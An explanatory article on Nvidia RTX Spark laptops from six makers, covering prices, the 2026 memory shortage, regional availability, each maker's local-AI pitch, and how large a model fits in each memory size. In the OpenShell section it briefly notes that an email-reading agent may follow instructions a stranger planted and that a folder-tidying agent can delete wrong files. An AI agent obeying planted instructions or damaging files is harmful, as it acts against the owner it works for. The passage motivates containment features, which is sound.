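TechSpot called the Surface expensive even next to Apple's MacBook Pro, which also has unified memory. It gave no MacBook Pro price or configuration, so the price difference for equal memory is unclear.

In its speed tests, Microsoft compared RTX Spark laptops with a 16-inch MacBook Pro that had Apple's M5 Pro chip, all with 64GB of memory. The fairest price comparison would use those same machines with the same amount of storage. Comparing a $2,599.99 Surface with the cheapest MacBook Pro would mostly show how much memory and storage each company includes in its base model.

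Other Surface laptops allow a closer comparison. Staples lists the *Microsoft Surface 8th Edition 15" Touchscreen Laptop*, with an Intel processor, 32GB of memory and a 1TB drive, at $3,749.99. The RTX Spark Surface with the same memory and storage costs $50 less and has an Nvidia graphics processor. With 64GB, the Intel laptop costs $5,299.99 at Staples. The RTX Spark Surface with 128GB costs $600 more than that.

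The Surface Laptop Ultra looks like good value compared with that Intel laptop, but not compared with a Qualcomm Surface, unless the buyer has a use for the graphics. Staples lists a 15-inch Surface Laptop 8 with a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip, 32GB and a 1TB drive at $2,999.99, which is $700 less than the 20-core RTX Spark model. The Surface Laptop 8 would be more sensible for someone who keeps many programs open but has no interest in local AI, games or video editing.

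### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026. By October 9, according to GamesRadar+, shortages had thrown its price into chaos.

The price of going from 32GB to 64GB of memory on Microsoft's older laptops doubled from $400 to $800 in six months. In December 2025, Microsoft sold a 15-inch Surface Laptop with a Snapdragon chip and a 1TB drive for $2,099.99 with 32GB and $2,499.99 with 64GB. By June 2026, the full prices for a 13.8-inch Surface Laptop with the same kind of chip and the same storage were $2,749.99 and $3,549.99, according to Microsoft. With 32GB, the smaller laptop cost $650 more than the larger one had in December.

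The table compares steps in which only the memory changes.

| Laptop | Memory step | Added cost | Cost per added gigabyte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-inch Surface Laptop, Snapdragon (December 2025) | 32 to 64GB | $400 | $12.50 |
| 13.8-inch Surface Laptop, Snapdragon (June 2026) | 32 to 64GB | $800 | $25.00 |
| 15-inch Surface, Intel (at Staples) | 32 to 64GB | $1,550 | $48.44 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, RTX Spark (October 2026) | 32 to 128GB | $2,200 | $22.92 |

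Microsoft's price for extra memory in its RTX Spark laptop isn't unusually high for 2026. The comparison slightly favors the Ultra, because its memory upgrade is three times as large as the others and the average price per gigabyte may hide a higher price for the first few. The June figures are list prices. At the time, Microsoft was selling the 64GB model for $550 below list, and the 32GB model was out of stock.

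Whole laptops became more expensive too. The previous generation of the Surface Pro, Microsoft's tablet with an optional keyboard, started at $999. Microsoft raised that to $1,199 early in 2026 and launched the new generation at $1,499, according to PetaPixel's *Microsoft’s New Surface Devices Arrive With Much Higher Prices* (2026). The newer tablet also has a faster processor, so memory can't account for the whole increase. Yanko Design's *Microsoft Just Raised Surface Prices $500* still attributes the higher Surface prices largely to component costs, which demand for AI hardware has pushed up.

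None of the six makers is known to have blamed the memory shortage for its RTX Spark prices. GamesRadar+ made that connection, pointing out how much memory these laptops need. The explanation is very plausible, because laptops for local AI need more memory than almost any other kind, which leaves their makers especially exposed to rising memory prices.

### Discounts, trade-ins and a puzzling $2,399

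Prices had changed little by the end of November. Microsoft still listed the Surface Laptop Ultra from $2,599.99, but ASUS had discounted its smaller laptop, the ProArt P14. Roach (2026), in *Save $200 with surprising deals on new Nvidia RTX Spark-powered Asus ProArt*, reported on November 25 that the 24GB and 32GB versions were both $200 cheaper. This was two days before Black Friday, so the discount may have been a temporary sale. If the 24GB model's regular price was still $2,599.99, it now cost $2,399.99 and was the cheapest RTX Spark laptop with a confirmed price. Any discounts from Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI are unconfirmed.

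A starting price of $2,399 for RTX Spark laptops had already appeared on October 18 in AiSeek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (2026), apparently an automated summary, which credited Nvidia's blog but didn't name a model. However, Roach reported at the time that preorders started at $2,599, and the Japanese news site CoRRiENTE gave the same figure in *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026), its account of Nvidia's announcement on October 16.

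The $2,399 figure could have come from a brief offer, a price for a group such as students, or a mistake. The ASUS discount matches it almost exactly but came more than five weeks later, so it can't explain the October figure unless the same offer had briefly run before. No laptop is known to have sold at $2,399 when the range launched, and the evidence for a starting price of $2,599.99 is much stronger.

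During the preorder period, Microsoft also offered a trade-in deal, inviting shoppers to "break up with your MacBook and get up to $1,000". At best, that would reduce the cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra to $1,599.99. The conditions are unconfirmed, including which MacBooks qualify for the full amount and whether the $1,000 is a bonus or includes the value of the old laptop. A recent MacBook Pro might sell for $1,000 or more anyway, so the discount is only the amount by which Microsoft's quote exceeds what the MacBook would sell for elsewhere.

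## Where and when could people buy them?

All six makers were taking preorders in the United States by October 9, and the first laptops shipped there on October 16. Microsoft's American store ran out of the 128GB Surface Laptop Ultra during the preorder period. Sales in Germany also began on October 16. By late November, one Malaysian retailer had four models in stock and could order two more. Local dates and prices are unconfirmed for the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Australia.

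### Which models shipped on October 16

The evidence is strongest for Microsoft and ASUS. *Microsoft finally confirms Surface Laptop Ultra pricing and release date* (Bowden, 2026) reported that Microsoft expected to start shipping the laptop on October 16. Stout gave the same date for the first American units of ASUS's ProArt P16 and the smaller ProArt P14.

The dates for Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI are less specific. GamesRadar+ included all four in its preorder guide and gave October 16 as the release date for the whole range. Some of their models may have shipped a little later, but each company had at least one laptop available by October 28.

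HP's OmniBook X 14 has the least certain availability. It appeared briefly in HP's American store before the launch, which suggests that HP was nearly ready to sell it, but its shipping date is unconfirmed.

| Laptop | US availability |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | Shipments expected from October 16 |
| ASUS ProArt P16 and P14 | First units due October 16 |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | October 16 release; exact shipping date unconfirmed |
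| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | October 16 release; exact shipping date unconfirmed |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | October 16 release; exact shipping date unconfirmed |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | October 16 release; exact shipping date unconfirmed |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | Unconfirmed |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | Unconfirmed |

A model's launch date may not apply to every memory size. ASUS took American orders for 128GB laptops from the start, and Stout gave no later date for them, so they probably began shipping with the rest. Microsoft also took orders for its 128GB version, and buyers who ordered before it sold out presumably got theirs from October 16. It is unconfirmed whether Dell, HP or Lenovo had 128GB laptops ready that day.

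Timm found laptops with 24 to 128GB of memory on sale in Germany on October 16. German retailers had started listing the 48GB versions from ASUS and Microsoft only after October 7.

### American shops

Best Buy, the largest American electronics chain, took most of the preorders, according to GamesRadar+. It had the cheapest ProArt P14, and Amazon had the cheapest Surface. Windows Central's *RTX Spark laptops are officially here* listed the online retailer Antonline among the first shops to sell the laptops.

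Where to look for an ASUS laptop depends on how much memory the buyer wants:

| ASUS memory size | Where ASUS sells it in the US |
| --- | --- |
| 24, 32, 36 and 48GB | ASUS's online shop, Best Buy's website and participating Best Buy stores |
| 64GB | Mainly ASUS's online shop and Best Buy |
| 128GB | Mainly ASUS's online shop and Best Buy; also Micro Center |

Stout mentions Best Buy's physical stores only for the versions with up to 48GB. Someone who wants to try the keyboard and screen before spending more than $5,000 on the 128GB version may therefore have to try a cheaper one in a store and then order online. Micro Center is also worth checking, though it has far fewer stores than Best Buy.

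### Germany, and how much of the price is tax

German buyers can configure the Surface in Microsoft's own online shop, which gives them more choice than the other makers offer in Germany. Retailers sell it too, including Notebooksbilliger, which had a 48GB version on launch day.

Microsoft's German starting price of €2,899 looks much higher than its American one of $2,599.99, but the two are not directly comparable. German shops must include value-added tax (VAT) in the prices they show to consumers, and the standard rate is 19%. American shops add sales tax at the checkout. Without VAT, the German price is

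€2,899 ÷ 1.19 ≈ €2,436,

so about €463 of it is tax.

Comparing that with the American price requires an exchange rate. At an assumed $1.15 per euro, the calculation is as follows:

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| German price, with VAT | $3,334 |
| American price, without sales tax | $2,600 |
| Difference | $734 |
| Part of the difference due to VAT | $532 |
| Remainder | $202 |

VAT accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference, though this share depends on the exchange rate. At about $1.07 per euro, the prices without tax would be equal and VAT would explain the whole difference. At $1.20, it would explain a little under two-thirds. The rest could cover things such as shipping, warranty costs or a margin for currency changes.

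Most Americans pay sales tax too. At a rate of 8%, the cheapest Surface would cost about $2,808, and the German buyer would pay $526 more instead of $734 more. A freelance video editor or programmer in Germany who is registered for VAT can usually reclaim the tax on a work laptop, which lowers the price to about €2,436.

### Malaysia

The most detailed confirmed prices outside the United States and Germany come from Malaysia, where the retailer Emarque covers all six makers in *RTX Spark Laptops*. By late November, Emarque had the Surface, both ProArts and the MSI in stock and promised to ship them within one to three working days. It orders the two Lenovo laptops from Lenovo and confirms a dispatch date only after the customer has paid. Dell sells its laptop through its own Malaysian online store. HP had not set Malaysian prices for either OmniBook.

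The table gives Emarque's prices in ringgit (RM), Malaysia's currency. It is unclear whether they include tax. The last column shows each Malaysian starting price divided by the American one.

| Laptop | Price in Malaysia | Availability at Emarque | Ringgit per US dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | From RM12,499 | In stock | 4.81 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | From RM13,999 | To order | 4.67 |
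| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | RM13,999 | To order | Unknown |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | From RM18,999 | In stock | 7.31 |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | From RM18,999 | In stock | 5.59 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | From RM19,699 | In stock | 5.97 |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | Unconfirmed | Not yet; sold by Dell | Unknown |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 and X 14 | Not set | Not yet | Unknown |

In the last column, Microsoft's and Lenovo's figures are close together, but the ProArt P14's is about 50% higher than the Surface's, even though both laptops start at the same price in the United States. All the figures would be close if every maker sold the same base model in both countries, with similar taxes and margins.

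The P14 probably costs more in Malaysia because the cheapest model there has more memory, a larger drive or the 20-core chip. The P14 and P16 also start at the same price in Malaysia, while the P16 costs about $800 more in the United States, which suggests that the base models differ between the two countries. ASUS or its distributor could also be charging more in Malaysia for the same hardware, but that alone wouldn't explain why the two ProArts start at the same price there.

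This makes starting prices a poor guide to which brand is cheapest in a given country. Emarque advises against converting American prices, because they leave out Malaysian duty, warranty and support.

### Other countries

CoRRiENTE reported that the makers were selling the laptops worldwide through their own online stores and major retailers, with prices and configurations that vary by region. A maker's local online store is therefore the obvious place to check in countries without confirmed details. Not every model was necessarily on sale everywhere on October 16, and Malaysia is an example of how long the wait for some of them could be.

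Best Buy also has stores in Canada, but the reported prices and dates for the laptops were for the United States, so its preorders don't confirm when or whether Canadians could buy them. Prices and sale dates in South Africa are also unconfirmed, although Gibson covered Nvidia's announcement for a South African news site.

Nvidia's launch events give some idea of where people could see the laptops. AiSeek counted six and named five of the cities:

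- Berlin
- Istanbul, at a branch of the electronics retailer Vatan Bilgisayar
- San Francisco, at a Best Buy store
- Seoul, in a lobby of the COEX convention and shopping complex
- Taipei, at a venue called Muse Garden

The sixth location is unconfirmed. AiSeek's account needs some caution because it also gave the doubtful starting price of $2,399, but there is separate evidence for Berlin. Kleffmann (2026), in *Nvidia RTX Spark Launch Celebration at Xperion Berlin*, reported that Nvidia was showing the laptops on Alexanderplatz, a square in central Berlin, before its GTC Berlin conference.

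The Istanbul event took place at a retailer, Vatan Bilgisayar, which probably sold the laptops or planned to. The events in Seoul and Taipei are weaker evidence of local sales, since Nvidia could show laptops there before the makers had set local prices.

Buyers can import one, but they may have to pay tax on arrival and get used to a foreign keyboard layout. Repairs could be a bigger problem with a laptop this expensive, because the maker may not honor the warranty in another country, or may ask the owner to send the machine back to where they bought it.

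### Shortages and sold-out versions

In August, two months before the launch, Windows Central's *Market response has far exceeded our expectations* (2026) reported that retailers wanted far more ProArt laptops than ASUS had expected, and that the company couldn't make enough.

Microsoft's 128GB Surface then sold out in the United States shortly after preorders opened. Wilson reported in *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders* that shoppers could no longer order the version with a 1TB drive, while the other Surface configurations remained available. Microsoft hadn't announced when it would return, and it is unconfirmed whether it was back in stock by early December.

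The sell-out shows that at least some people were willing to pay $5,899.99 for the most memory, but not how many, because Microsoft published neither sales figures nor the number of laptops it had made. Wilson noted that a small initial stock may have contributed. A laptop at that price is a niche product, so Microsoft may have prepared very few.

The late-November discount on the cheaper ProArt P14 models suggests that their supply had improved, because companies seldom cut the price of something they can't make enough of. But shops often discount a limited number of popular products on Black Friday to attract customers, so these models may still have been scarce. The discount is also little evidence about the supply of the 64GB and 128GB versions.

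## How did each maker present its laptop for local AI?

Most of the AI features in these laptops come from Nvidia and Microsoft, and all six makers get them. ASUS adds its own AI software, but we have not confirmed whether Dell, HP, Lenovo or MSI does. The sales pitches differ more than the software. Microsoft puts local AI first, HP aims its pitch at developers who build AI agents, and Dell mostly promises a fast computer for video editors.

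### Installing an agent

To run a local agent, owners used to have to choose a model, find software to run it, pick a suitable quantization and keep everything up to date. RTX Spark laptops come with guided setup for GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi and WorkBuddy, as Gibson reported, so owners don't have to type commands into a terminal.

Nvidia explained in September how this works in Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research. After one click, Hermes detects the Nvidia graphics processor, selects a model and settings to suit it, and runs the model with llama.cpp, a widely used free program for local AI. Hermes also remembers information between sessions and can save a way of doing a task for later.

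An agent installed on the laptop may still use a model in the cloud. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, is best known as a cloud service. Perplexity's agent can do whole tasks locally but can also pass parts of them to more than 15 cloud models. Anyone who cares where the model runs can check the agent's settings after installing it.

Nvidia also supplies models. At launch it promoted Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion parameters and specializes in using other programs and completing multistep tasks. Nvidia offers it for "supported RTX Spark configurations", so it may not suit every laptop. On October 28, Rastogi introduced Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which turns recorded speech into text in 40 languages, labels the speakers and answers questions such as what people decided in a meeting. The quantized versions, which would be the practical ones for a laptop, were still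 to come.

A local agent may run for hours in the background, competing with the owner's other programs for the graphics processor. A new setting in the Nvidia App lets the owner decide which gets priority. For example, a video editor could favor Premiere during the day and the agent over lunch.

### OpenShell and Execution Containers

An agent needs access to files and programs to be useful, but that access also makes it risky. An agent that tidies a folder can delete the wrong files, and one that reads email may follow instructions that a stranger has planted there.

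Microsoft offers a Windows feature called Execution Containers, which helps users control what an agent is allowed to do. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), published at the end of May, describes the general approach as "OS-enforced identity, containment and manageability". Identity should let Windows tell an agent's actions from its owner's. Containment keeps the agent from using anything without permission. For instance, an agent that sorts invoices could have access to the invoice folder but not to the owner's tax returns.

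Nvidia adds OpenShell to these Windows protections. Nvidia says it lets the owner set rules for what the agent may do and which questions it may send to the cloud. For example, the owner could keep everything from a medical folder on the laptop but allow a cloud model to help plan a holiday.

Nvidia and Microsoft promised in June that the Windows apps for Hermes and OpenClaw would have OpenShell built in. Rastogi announced the Hermes integration on October 28, 12 days after the laptops went on sale, so the first buyers may have used Hermes without OpenShell.

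Even with these protections, an incompetent agent can ruin the invoices if it has permission to edit them, so the owner will want a backup. OpenShell can disguise personal details, but the rest of a question may still identify someone. For example, a letter about the only dentist in a small town is easy to trace to that dentist even without the name.

### PAIR: running models for other computers

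PAIR (Personal AI Router) finds compatible computers on a home network and sends each AI request to one with spare capacity, so an RTX Spark laptop can run models for an older Windows, Linux or Mac computer.

Nvidia's example is an agent that prepares a "Sunday Reset" plan from a cluttered inbox. Hermes divides the work among several smaller agents. One might look for urgent messages while another picks out those that can wait. The agents would have to take turns if they all used one graphics processor, so PAIR spreads them across idle computers.

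As Nvidia describes it, each request under PAIR still goes to a single computer. PAIR can speed up a job that divides into many small ones, but it can't combine the memory of two 64GB laptops into 128GB to run a model too large for either.

PAIR isn't much of a reason to choose RTX Spark. The software is free, and the test version also works with Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards from the RTX 20 series onward and Macs with an M4 chip or newer. A laptop is also an awkward household server, since it's unavailable at home when its owner takes it to work. Walker uses a similar argument to promote Nvidia's compact desktops, which can keep agents running while the owner is away with the laptop.

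### What Microsoft means by "hybrid intelligence"

Microsoft describes dividing AI work between the PC and the cloud as "hybrid intelligence". Yusuf Mehdi, an executive vice president, said in Nvidia's launch announcement that AI can run locally "when it makes sense" and use the cloud when needed. At an event in San Francisco on October 7, chief executive Satya Nadella presented Windows as a home for agents that do many of their tasks locally (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*).

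The clearest example is Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft announced at the event that, with the owner's consent, Copilot will work with files on the laptop and use cloud computing when necessary. For example, it might find a contract on the drive and then use a larger cloud model to interpret a difficult clause.

Microsoft said to expect Copilot's hybrid features "in the coming months", according to *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026). Anyone who bought a laptop for these features on October 16 did so before they were available.

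*Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026) describes these features as an update for Copilot+ PCs in general, not only RTX Spark laptops. Copilot+ is Microsoft's label for computers with a capable neural processing unit (NPU), a part that runs smaller AI models on little power. RTX Spark laptops carry the label, but so do many cheaper ones. An RTX Spark laptop could run larger models locally, but Microsoft has not confirmed how much of Copilot's work it will let the laptop do.

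The term "hybrid" is vague, because it covers a laptop that sends 1% of questions to the cloud as well as one that sends 99%. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft made me sit through AI buzzwords to get to the good Windows and Surface news*, complained that jargon dominated the October event. Endicott liked the improved Windows search and the Surface Laptop Ultra, but thought both deserved a less confusing presentation.

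Microsoft also raised the limit on how much unified memory Windows lets the graphics processor use, which makes room for larger local AI models on all six makers' laptops.

### Microsoft: local AI comes first

Microsoft supplies Windows to the other five makers and also competes with them. It describes the Surface Laptop Ultra on its product page as "built for local AI and 3D graphics". In the page's description for search engines, Microsoft identifies the buyers as "world makers and creative pros". "World makers" presumably means people who build 3D scenes for games and films.

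After that opening, the page covers the case, chip, cooling and weight. Cooling matters for AI because an agent may keep the chip busy for much longer than a person opening documents would. Microsoft claims up to 2.5 times the thermal capacity of its 15-inch Surface Laptop 8, with less fan noise, but it presents this as a benefit for any demanding work.

The trade-in offer for MacBooks shows that Microsoft wants Apple's customers. That makes sense, since people who edit video or write software on a MacBook Pro already pay high prices for a laptop with unified memory. But owners who use Mac-only programs such as Final Cut Pro would have to replace those too, and local AI alone may not justify that.

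In a June statement for Nvidia's announcement, Brett Ostrum, who runs Microsoft's Surface business, described the buyers as creators, developers and engineers who need "serious performance" in a portable machine. Ostrum didn't mention AI, but by October Microsoft was making it the main selling point.

The Surface's AI software is mostly Windows software. Microsoft's Execution Containers and hybrid Copilot features aren't exclusive to the Surface. It is unconfirmed whether the Surface has any AI feature that the other five laptops lack.

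### ASUS: AI tools for people who make pictures and video

ASUS sells its laptops under the ProArt name, which it uses for products aimed at photographers, designers and video editors. It has the most specific AI pitch of the six, and two programs of its own to go with it. Stout reports that ASUS installs both before the laptop leaves the factory:

- MuseTree generates images and video with the FLUX and WAN models.
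- StoryCube recognizes scenes in photos and footage and helps organize the files.

MuseTree includes FLUX.2 Klein, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Its four billion parameters take up about 2GB at four bits each, so it fits easily on even the cheapest ProArt. The owner can make pictures without downloading a model or setting up ComfyUI, a popular but fairly technical program for AI images.

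In June, Nvidia claimed a speedup of up to 2.5 times and a "560% memory reduction" for its four-bit version of this model. The second figure can't be right as written, because a 100% reduction would mean the model used no memory. Nvidia may have meant that the original needs 5.6 times as much memory.

MuseTree distinguishes ASUS from the other makers, but it is not an advantage of the RTX Spark chip. ASUS was already shipping FLUX.2 Klein on ProArt laptops in June, four months before the first RTX Spark models. Owners of the other laptops can also run image models through ComfyUI, but ASUS saves its customers some setup, which helps photographers more than programmers.

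ASUS also offers bundles with Adobe Creative Cloud, and eligible laptops come with a Google AI bundle. The Google bundle presumably includes access to cloud models, so some buyers would get cloud AI with a laptop that ASUS promotes for local AI.

ASUS's larger claims match those Nvidia made for RTX Spark in June: the laptops can run language models with up to 120 billion parameters, generate 4K video with AI, edit 12K video and handle 3D scenes of more than 90GB. These figures describe the most the chip can do, and a ProArt with 24GB of memory has far too little for the largest of those models.

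### HP: developers who build agents

HP addressed AI developers the most explicitly. In the June announcement, its interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, promised "unprecedented portable power for agentic developers", presumably meaning people who write AI agents or use them to write software. These developers are more likely than most people to want a large model on their own machine, where they can test an agent hundreds of times without paying for each attempt. With CUDA, they can later move their work to Nvidia hardware in a data center.

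In its summary of the launch models, Microsoft pitches HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 and OmniBook X 14 to a broader audience of creators, gamers and AI developers. It promises "powerful local AI performance" but names no AI model or task, which is too vague to help anyone choose between the two laptops, or between HP and another maker. Broussard also talked about thinness, the Windows ecosystem and efficient memory, which a video editor might care about just as much.

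### Lenovo and MSI: something for everyone

Lenovo's chairman, Yuanqing Yang, called RTX Spark "an exciting leap forward for AI-native computing" and promised "smarter AI for all", but his statement didn't mention anything the Yoga Pro 9n does with AI. Microsoft's summary describes the Yoga more concretely, without mentioning AI, as a portable, powerful laptop for creators with long battery life.

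The Yoga's drawing touchpad fits the second description better, because a pen is useful to an illustrator whether or not the laptop runs a language model.

MSI put "AI+" in its laptop's name. Its chief executive, Jeans Huang, described RTX Spark as a platform for people who want AI acceleration, content creation and strong gaming performance in one device. In its summary, Microsoft adds "professionals" to the list of buyers and promises "advanced AI experiences". The rest of the summary describes a folding design, a 16-inch tandem OLED screen and a 99.9-watt-hour battery.

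"AI acceleration" means that the Nvidia chip runs AI software faster, which is equally true of the other five makers' laptops. MSI's clearest advantage is the folding screen, so someone who chooses the Prestige for its "AI+" label may be paying for that screen rather than for faster AI.

### Dell: a creator's laptop that also runs AI

Dell said the least about AI, even though its laptop has the highest starting price of the six main models. It markets the laptop to creators as the "Creator Edition", and Michael Dell said in June that creators "shouldn't have to choose between portability and performance". Dell mentioned the large unified memory but not local models or agents.

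Microsoft's summary lists smoother playback of 4K video, faster exports and, last, "a more seamless experience with AI tools". The AI tools could be ones inside Premiere or Photoshop, which a video editor already uses. The summary also describes a tandem OLED screen, an SD card reader and an HDMI port, which would suit someone who works on location.

Dell's modest pitch may be the most realistic one for its intended buyers. Many video editors will never install Hermes and have little interest in a 120-billion-parameter model, but they may well want AI to speed up work in programs they already use, such as finding every cut in an hour of footage in Premiere.

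The table summarizes the pitches. The last column leaves out the Nvidia and Windows software that all six share.

| Maker | Buyers it has in mind | What it promises about AI | AI software from the maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASUS | Creators | Image and video generation, models up to 120 billion parameters, no usage fees | MuseTree and StoryCube |
| Dell | Creators | Smoother use of AI tools | Unconfirmed |
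| HP | Creators, gamers and AI developers | Local AI performance, especially for developers of agents | Unconfirmed |
| Lenovo | Creators, gamers and AI developers | New AI experiences, without specific tasks | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Creators, developers and engineers | A laptop "built for local AI" | Nothing confirmed beyond Windows |
| MSI | Creators, professionals and gamers | AI acceleration and "advanced AI experiences" | Unconfirmed |

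### Why run AI on a laptop at all?

Microsoft makes the privacy argument for local AI to organizations that have rules about where they keep their data. A lawyer, for example, might not want to send a client's documents to another company's data center, and may not be allowed to.

"Local" describes where the model runs, and a local agent can still send information elsewhere as part of its job. In one of Nvidia's examples for Perplexity's agent, a start-up wants to know why new customers lose interest. The agent analyzes the customer data on the PC, where the full data stays, and then posts its main findings to the team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, as the owner asked.

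On cost, ASUS says local AI replaces charges per token or per generated image. This matters most with agents, because a single request can lead to dozens of steps that each use tokens. Nvidia uses the term "token anxiety" for the worry that every experiment adds to the bill.

Electricity for a local model costs very little. A chip that draws 80 watts for 24 hours uses

80 watts × 24 hours = 1.92 kilowatt-hours,

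or about 35 cents' worth at an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The screen and the rest of the laptop add a little more.

The hardware is the expensive part. Suppose someone pays Microsoft's $2,200 for the step from 32GB to 128GB only for AI, and cancels a cloud subscription:

| Assumed cloud subscription | Time to recover $2,200 |
| --- | --- |
| $20 a month | 110 months, or just over nine years |
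| $200 a month | 11 months |

The first buyer would probably replace the laptop long before it paid for itself. The second might save money, but only if the local model is good enough to replace the subscription. Whether a developer who pays per token saves money depends on how heavily they use agents. Someone who needs 128GB for 3D scenes anyway gets the AI capacity at no extra cost.

A local model also works without an internet connection, which is useful on a plane, on a film set in the countryside or during an outage. Microsoft calls this kind of computing "always-available", though agents that book flights or search the web can't do much offline.

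### The strongest models run only in the cloud

The main objection to local AI is that the companies that make the best models don't let people download them, so extra memory wouldn't help. The largest models that people can download don't fit in 128GB. For difficult programming or a complicated legal question, a cheap laptop using a good cloud model may therefore give a better answer than a $5,900 laptop running a model locally.

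Nvidia's slogans obscure this. In June, chief executive Jensen Huang listed "Frontier models" among the things RTX Spark puts on a laptop, although "frontier" usually refers to the most capable models in existence. On its product page, Nvidia says of personal agents that "it all stays local," yet the company also makes Switchyard, a program that sends some of an agent's work to the cloud.

Switchyard, which is available in Hermes, addresses the objection by automatically choosing between local and cloud models. Walker says everyday tasks can run on the device while "advanced reasoning" uses the cloud. For example, an agent might sort a hundred emails locally and use a cloud model only for the two that need a careful reply. ASUS also lets its customers choose local, cloud or hybrid operation.

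This compromise is sensible and probably saves money for people who use agents heavily, but it weakens some of the arguments for buying the laptop. The owner still pays for cloud AI, even if the bill is smaller. Nadella's goal of "unmetered intelligence" applies only to the local part. Without an internet connection, the harder tasks have to wait or go to a weaker model.

Cost and privacy can also favor different choices. An agent interpreting a medical report may have reason to use the cloud because the report is complicated, but also reason to keep it on the laptop because it is private. Switchyard is meant to match the model to the task, while OpenShell can enforce the owner's privacy rules. Hermes has both, but it is unconfirmed which takes priority when they conflict.

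Perplexity's agent handles this more simply by asking permission before it sends content to the cloud. That gives owners a clear choice, unless it asks so often that they click "yes" without reading.

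## How large an AI model fits in each memory size?

Only the laptops with 128GB of memory can comfortably run the 120-billion-parameter models that Nvidia says RTX Spark can run. At the usual precision, a 64GB laptop can hold about 90 billion parameters, a 32GB laptop about 37 billion and a 24GB laptop about 23 billion. Stronger quantization roughly doubles those numbers but makes the models less accurate. Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter model that barely fits on a 32GB laptop.

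### The size of the weights

A short formula gives the memory that a model's weights need:

gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes. At four bits each, 70 billion parameters take up

70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35GB,

and 120 billion take up 60GB. On a 64GB laptop, the larger model would leave 4GB for everything else, which is the least that Windows 11 officially needs by itself.

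In practice, "four-bit" models are larger than the formula suggests. Developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, and four-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia tested quantized versions that average 4.8 to 4.9 bits per parameter. At 4.8 bits, a model with 120 billion parameters needs

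120 × 4.8 ÷ 8 = 72GB,

so it doesn't fit on a 64GB laptop at all.

### The conversation and Windows

A model also needs memory for the conversation. It stores some intermediate results for every token so far, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it adds another. Developers call this the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds, and it grows steadily as the conversation gets longer.

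Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, measured the cache for Nvidia's Bolt model. Eight of its layers store keys and values, each in two sets of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. Each token therefore takes up

8 layers × 2 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (keys and values) × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes.

At 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache comes to 1.07GB, which matches the measurement exactly. At a quarter of that length, it needs a quarter of the memory.

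Bolt uses unusually little memory for conversations, because its other 80 layers have no such cache. Bartlett calculates that if all 88 did, a novel-length conversation would take up 11 times as much memory, or 11.8GB. Two models of the same size can therefore differ by many gigabytes in memory use when given a long document. An agent that divides its work among several smaller agents may also need a separate cache for each.

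A reasonable allowance for Windows, a browser and a few small programs is 8GB, though a large Premiere project will need much more. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized models, leaves a similar amount free. It recommends about 32GB of memory for a 23.6GB model file, and 48 to 64GB for more headroom.

Windows also limits how much of the memory the graphics processor may use. The limit for ordinary integrated graphics has long been about half. On a 128GB laptop that would be 64GB, too little for the 72GB model above, so Nvidia's claim depends on Microsoft's decision to raise the limit. The new limit is unconfirmed. Owners can find it in Task Manager under "shared GPU memory".

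### What fits on each laptop

The table sets aside 8GB for Windows and other programs and 2GB for the conversation and the model's other working memory, and assumes that the graphics processor can use all the rest. The 4.8-bit column shows what fits with ordinary four-bit quantization, and the 2.4-bit column shows what fits with compression as strong as Nvidia used for Bolt.

| Laptop memory | Left for the weights | Largest model at 4.8 bits | Largest model at 2.4 bits | Example |
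| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24GB | 14GB | 23 billion parameters | 47 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B (about 4GB in use) |
| 32GB | 22GB | 37 billion | 73 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion (18GB) |
| 48GB | 38GB | 63 billion | 127 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 74 billion (22GB) |
| 64GB | 54GB | 90 billion | 180 billion | Any model with 70 billion (42GB) |
| 128GB | 118GB | 197 billion | 393 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 120 billion (72GB) |

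These limits are approximate. A "24GB" laptop has about 25.8 billion bytes of memory, because memory makers count in powers of two, while model file sizes are usually given in decimal gigabytes. That adds about 7% to every row. Closing the browser frees a little more. Google's Gemma 4 26B would need 15.6GB at 4.8 bits, slightly more than the table allows on a 24GB laptop, but it might run with no other programs open.

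Bolt E4B, the small model in the first row, suits 24GB better. Nvidia (2026) designed it for voice assistants and game characters, and to leave room for other programs. Lightning, in the second row, is a general language model. Nvidia lists a four-bit version that runs on a single GeForce RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with 32GB of its own memory.

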